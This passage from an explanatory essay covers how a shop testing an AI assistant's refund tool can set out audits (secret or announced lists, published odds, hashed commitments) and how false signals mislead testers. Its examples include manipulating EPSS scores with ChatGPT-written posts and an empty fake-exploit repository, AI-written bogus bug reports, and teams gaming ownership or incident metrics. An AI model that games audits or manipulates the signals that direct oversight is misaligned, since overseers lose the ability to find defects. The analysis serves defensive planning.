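| Announce which two | 2 | 2 |
| Announce six and check two of them | 6 | 6 |

Secrecy works very well when the requirements are cheap to meet but fails completely when they are expensive. Announcing the exact test gets two requirements met in either case. When the requirements are expensive, the shop does best to announce a list of six and test two drawn from it at random. Each listed requirement then has a one-in-three chance of being checked, so neglecting it costs the supplier $3,333 on average, more than the $3,000 cost of meeting it. With a list of seven, the average cost of neglect would fall below $3,000. The shop should list the requirements that prevent the largest losses, because the supplier may neglect the rest.

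Police sometimes concentrate enforcement in certain periods for a similar reason. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police trying to minimize crime may do best with occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. A shop that can't run enough checks to influence its supplier all year could likewise pick one month at random and announce that it will check every update that month.

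An announcement can also correct mistaken beliefs. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that Rajasthan's drivers expected a crackdown to last only about three days. In their simulations, the best plan for 20 surprise checkpoints cut drunk driving by 67%, and announcing that the campaign had begun, but not where each checkpoint would be, raised this to 72%. The police considered an awareness campaign but didn't run one, so this result comes only from the model.

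None of this works on an outside attacker, who faces no penalty from the refund tool's audit. Deterrence also can't prevent mistakes the supplier doesn't know it is making. To fix those, the supplier needs to know what is wrong, which a published test can reveal.

Publishing a test also lets researchers repeat it and customers use it to compare suppliers. SecureBio's virology result for GPT-6 Astra was close to OpenAI's own, which makes both more credible. If a company keeps its whole plan secret, it could choose easy tests, or leave out a component because its managers would rather not know the result, and outsiders would not know to object.

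### Publishing the odds but not the draw

The shop can get some benefits of both approaches by publishing its odds and keeping the result of each draw secret for a time. In the audit example, it would announce that the refund tool has a two-thirds chance of being audited and the filter one-third. Customers could question these numbers, and an attacker who knew them still couldn't raise the expected loss above $20,000.

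Outsiders also need to know that the shop followed its odds. They can tell little from the first few audits alone. If the first three all covered the refund tool, the shop might have stopped drawing lots, but following the odds would give the same result 30% of the time. Twelve in a row would be much more suspicious, because following the odds would produce that less than 1% of the time.

A cryptographic commitment would provide earlier evidence. An independent party could make the draw, write down the result with a long random string, and publish a hash, a short code computed from that text. Once the party released the text, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the result. Without the random string, an attacker could hash each of the two possible results and see which one matched.

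How long the lottery's result should stay secret depends on who might exploit it. A supplier has to finish its work before the inspection, so the shop can release the result as soon as the inspection is over. An outside attacker can wait until the assistant is on sale and then read which component the shop audited. If the shop has to publish the result at launch, the lottery leaves an expected loss of $40,000, and auditing the refund tool every time would be better.

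The shop could instead report at launch that it had an audit and that its developers fixed what the audit found, but wait to name the audited component until a later audit has covered the other one. Customers would get a less informative report in the meantime. Publishing the odds also gives attackers and suppliers a reason to influence the estimates behind them. A supplier that makes its component look safe can lower the chance that it is audited without knowing anything about the draw.

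## False signals that misdirect testing

The marginal-return rule turns estimates into hours, so anyone who can change an estimate can move the hours without knowing the plan. An adversary might make a dangerous component look safe, make a harmless one look dangerous, or use up testers' time with worthless reports. In the shop's example, these would have the following effects:

| False signal | Hours on the refund tool | Loss averted |
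|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | $72,200 |
| The refund tool seems to have a 10% chance of a defect instead of 30% | 62 | $66,600 |
| A defect in the instructions seems ten times as costly as it is | 92 | $66,700 |
| Bogus reports take up 50 of the 200 hours | 85 | $61,000 |

Understating the refund tool's defect probability by a factor of three does about as much damage as overstating the cost of a defect in the instructions by a factor of ten. Someone who plans to attack the refund tool would rather understate its defect probability, which leaves an expected loss of $32,400 there, than use the instructions as a decoy, which leaves $24,000. The flood of reports does the most damage overall, and its sender doesn't need to know how the shop makes its estimates.

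### A fake exploit and invented posts

EPSS, which predicts attacks on published flaws, relies partly on information that anyone can post. In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) tested whether this makes it easy to manipulate. He chose an old flaw in an IBM messaging product that had little attention on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He used ChatGPT to write posts about the flaw and created a GitHub repository named as if it contained an exploit, though it held only an empty file. The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its percentile rose from the 41st to the 51st.

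Those scores are almost certainly probabilities of 0.1% and 0.14%, although they look like 10% and 14%. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, put a flaw with a 10% probability at about the 88th percentile, so one at the 41st must have a far lower probability. Among 10,000 flaws like this one, the change would raise EPSS's estimate of the number that attackers will try to exploit from 10 to 14.

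Few defenders would have changed their plans because of the manipulated score. Jacobs and colleagues used a cutoff about 60 times higher, a probability of 8.8%, when they used EPSS to select 82% of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit. A team that looked only at percentiles might have taken the change more seriously, because the flaw had moved from the lower half of the ranking to the upper half.

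The test covered one flaw and changed two inputs at once, so it doesn't show whether the posts or the repository had more effect. Ikar acknowledges that something else could have raised the score, but the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

Lowering a dangerous flaw's score would be harder, because an adversary can't delete what other people have published. The adversary could instead push other flaws above it. The fixed-budget study's list has 1,919 flaws, so a flaw ranked 1,500th would drop off only if 420 lower-ranked flaws overtook it. Each of those would need a much larger score increase than Ikar achieved.

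Fake exploits could also hide a flaw indirectly. In *The PoC Pollution Problem*, h0wdy and hrbrmstr (2025) warn that broken AI-written exploits create blind spots and waste the time of engineers who build attack detectors. If an engineer wrote a detection rule from a fake exploit, sensors might miss the real attack, and EPSS would then have no record of it.

### Whether the weakness remains

Researchers had recognized the problem years earlier. Dumitraș (2015) described a program that used Twitter and vulnerability databases to detect exploits a median of two days before existing data sets did, but noted that Twitter's openness to everyone was a complication. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues wrote that someone might poison the data that the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) takes from GitHub and Twitter. They had no evidence of this happening and expected the variety of sources to limit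 any one adversary's influence, so they left a full investigation for later.

Empirical Security didn't mention Ikar's test when it announced version 4 in March 2025 or when it announced version 5. Version 4 added mentions of flaws from hundreds of web sources. Version 5 still depends on exploit code, one of the two inputs that Ikar manipulated, but its improved detection should make that input harder to fake. The version 5 announcement doesn't mention social media, the other input.

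The company came closest to a response in *Trojan RAT*, which describes 15 GitHub repositories that claimed to hold exploits but spread malware. The company's classifier gave none of them more than a 64% chance of being a real exploit. The company adds a repository to its exploit data only if it scores above 87%, so all 15 were kept out. This cutoff also excludes some real exploits, which the company accepts because it already has a large collection. The test was small, and a more convincing fake might still get through.

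Ikar's repository is still online. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2017-1235* lists it as an exploit but labels it a stub, and gives the flaw an EPSS probability of 0.6%, at about the 70th percentile. Shodan's *CVE-2017-1236* gives 0.5%, at the 64th percentile, for a similar flaw that Ikar didn't cover in the same IBM product. The gap is small, so the empty repository probably has little effect on the score now, although the two flaws aren't identical and the scores may come from different days.

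In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) warns that many commercial products treat GitHub exploits as signs of risk without checking them. False exploits may therefore mislead these products more easily. Peterson reports that the security company VulnCheck, which reviews public exploits by hand, had checked 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. It accepted about 45% of the new GitHub exploits, down from about 51%, and most often rejected one because the repository contained no exploit.

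### Floods of bogus reports

Many software projects invite the public to report vulnerabilities, and some pay bug bounties for valid reports. Language models have made it easy to write plausible reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Under the name bagder, he counted 520 bug bounty reports in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, of which 78 (15%) described real vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine by early July. About 20% were "AI slop", his term for obvious machine-written junk. Removing all the slop would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%, so most of the wasted effort went on reports that were harder to dismiss. Stenberg suspected that AI had written many of those too.

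If the share of reports that are genuine falls from 15% to 5%, reading them can cost more than it saves. Suppose a genuine report saves the shop $2,000, as repairing the double refund would, and checking each report takes an hour of a tester's time, which costs $175. At 15%, the average report saves $300, which is more than the cost of checking it. At 5%, it saves $100, so the shop loses money. The shop breaks even when about 9% of reports are genuine.

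Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on payments. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, recounts that he first required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the flood of reports.

The curl project closed its bug bounty on February 1, 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that slop has not been a problem since curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling reports, in March. Almost every report now involves AI. Removing the reward probably discouraged people hoping for a payout, but AI models were also improving, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A ban on AI would have excluded useful reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than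 a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source reward program in October (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The company had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing imaginary bugs and others bugs with little impact. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) attributes the pause to staff being unable to keep up.

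Most of these senders probably wanted money or credit. But an adversary who had found a real flaw could send the same kind of reports to delay its discovery, and would gain even more if the project closed the channel an honest researcher might have used to report it.

### Organizational measures under scrutiny

Employees can also change the signals a developer uses to direct testing. Nagappan and colleagues point out that the Windows Vista engineers didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to alter their coding habits or reporting lines to affect it. That makes the finding more credible as a description of Vista, but the study can't show whether organizational measures would still predict failures once teams knew that a bad value brought extra testing.

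Several of the measures would be easy to manipulate. The study counted one edit each time an engineer submitted changed code, however many lines had changed, so a team could lower the count by submitting ten small changes together. If one engineer submitted everyone's work, the file would appear to have a single strong owner. Staff departures would be harder to disguise because the data on them come from the company's employment records.

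Suppose nobody at the shop owns the refund tool, but someone enters a name as its owner to avoid questions. With the likelihood ratio of four used earlier, the shop would give the tool about 100 hours of testing instead of 145 and avert about $6,700 less in expected losses.

Incident reports are the hardest signal to protect because they depend on people volunteering bad news. Suppose two teams each have 20 incidents, and one reports 16 while the other reports 4. If the developer assigns testing in proportion to reports, the more open team gets four times as much testing. If testing also delays that team's releases, its members will learn to report less, and the developer will lose its best source of information about the team.

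US workplace inspections provide some evidence against this worry. Employers themselves reported the injury rates that OSHA used to choose workplaces. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* nevertheless found no sign that employers near the cutoff had underreported to avoid one:

- OSHA set the cutoff after employers had sent in their figures, so they couldn't aim just below it.
- The number of workplaces at each injury rate changed smoothly around the cutoff, with no suspicious cluster below it.
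- Inspectors audited past injury records, which may have discouraged false ones.
- Among workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year, it cited only 0.32% of those above the cutoff for record-keeping violations, and 0.35% of those below.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Employers who didn't know the cutoff had no reason to cluster below it, so the pattern would be smooth even if employers at every injury rate left out a few cases. The low citation rates reflect only what inspectors noticed and chose to cite. Employers also had less to fear than a small software team might, because OSHA visited only 16% of the workplaces on its two lists in one inspection cycle, whereas a developer with four teams could act on every report.

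### Protecting the signals

A developer could easily copy OSHA's timing by collecting incident reports first and then deciding how many should trigger extra testing. After a few releases, teams would learn roughly what that number is, so the developer would also need to check the records, as OSHA did.

Signals are more reliable when they are hard to fake. A shop whose AI assistant issues refunds could require anyone who reports a refund trick to carry it out on a test copy of the assistant, where a program could confirm the wrong payment without using a tester's time. The shop would then miss reports from people who noticed something odd but couldn't reproduce it.

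A refundable deposit would also discourage junk reports. Curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. If 5% of reports are genuine and senders forfeit $60 for each bad one, they lose about $2 per report on average, while a researcher who is right 15% of the time still gains over $100 per report. But some honest people can't or won't risk $60, and if they keep a single serious flaw to themselves, it could cost far more than the deposits save.

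Using several independent sources limits how much an adversary can mislead testers by manipulating one. Suppose customers complain about 40% of defective components and 10% of sound ones, which gives a complaint a likelihood ratio of four. If an adversary plants complaints about a fifth of all components at random, those shares rise to 52% and 28%, and the ratio falls to 1.9. Adding a second signal with a ratio of four that the adversary can't reach would raise the combined ratio to about 7. But Ikar produced both the posts and the repository, so they weren't independent, and a news site that repeated the posts would have added no information. Each source also takes work to maintain, and EPSS had to drop several that stopped updating.

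Keeping the scoring formula secret also makes manipulation harder. Koscinski and colleagues note that the organization behind EPSS doesn't share its data, model or source code. But this secrecy means outsiders can't easily check whether someone has manipulated a score.

Random checks can test the signals. The shop's managers could pick ten components at random from a larger product and ask each listed owner to explain a recent change. If 30% of the names were false, the check would have a 97% chance of including at least one false name. If only 5% were false, the chance would be 40%. At 15 minutes each, the ten conversations would cost about $440. Testing a few components that look safe would cost more, but would also show whether the signals still predict defects.

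People who report incidents need to be better off than people who hide them. Suppose reporting an incident adds ten hours of testing to a team's work, and hiding one adds 60 hours if an audit finds it. Reporting then means less work on average only if audits find more than one in six hidden incidents. The developer could audit less often if it paid for the extra testing from a central budget and didn't delay the team's other work, but the team would then have less incentive to prevent incidents.

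Anonymity protects people who fear their managers, as in the Australian database of anesthesia incidents, but it makes follow-up questions difficult and lets people send junk without consequences. The shop has few employees, so it could read every anonymous report from them but require strangers on the internet to show a working refund trick before a tester looks at their reports.
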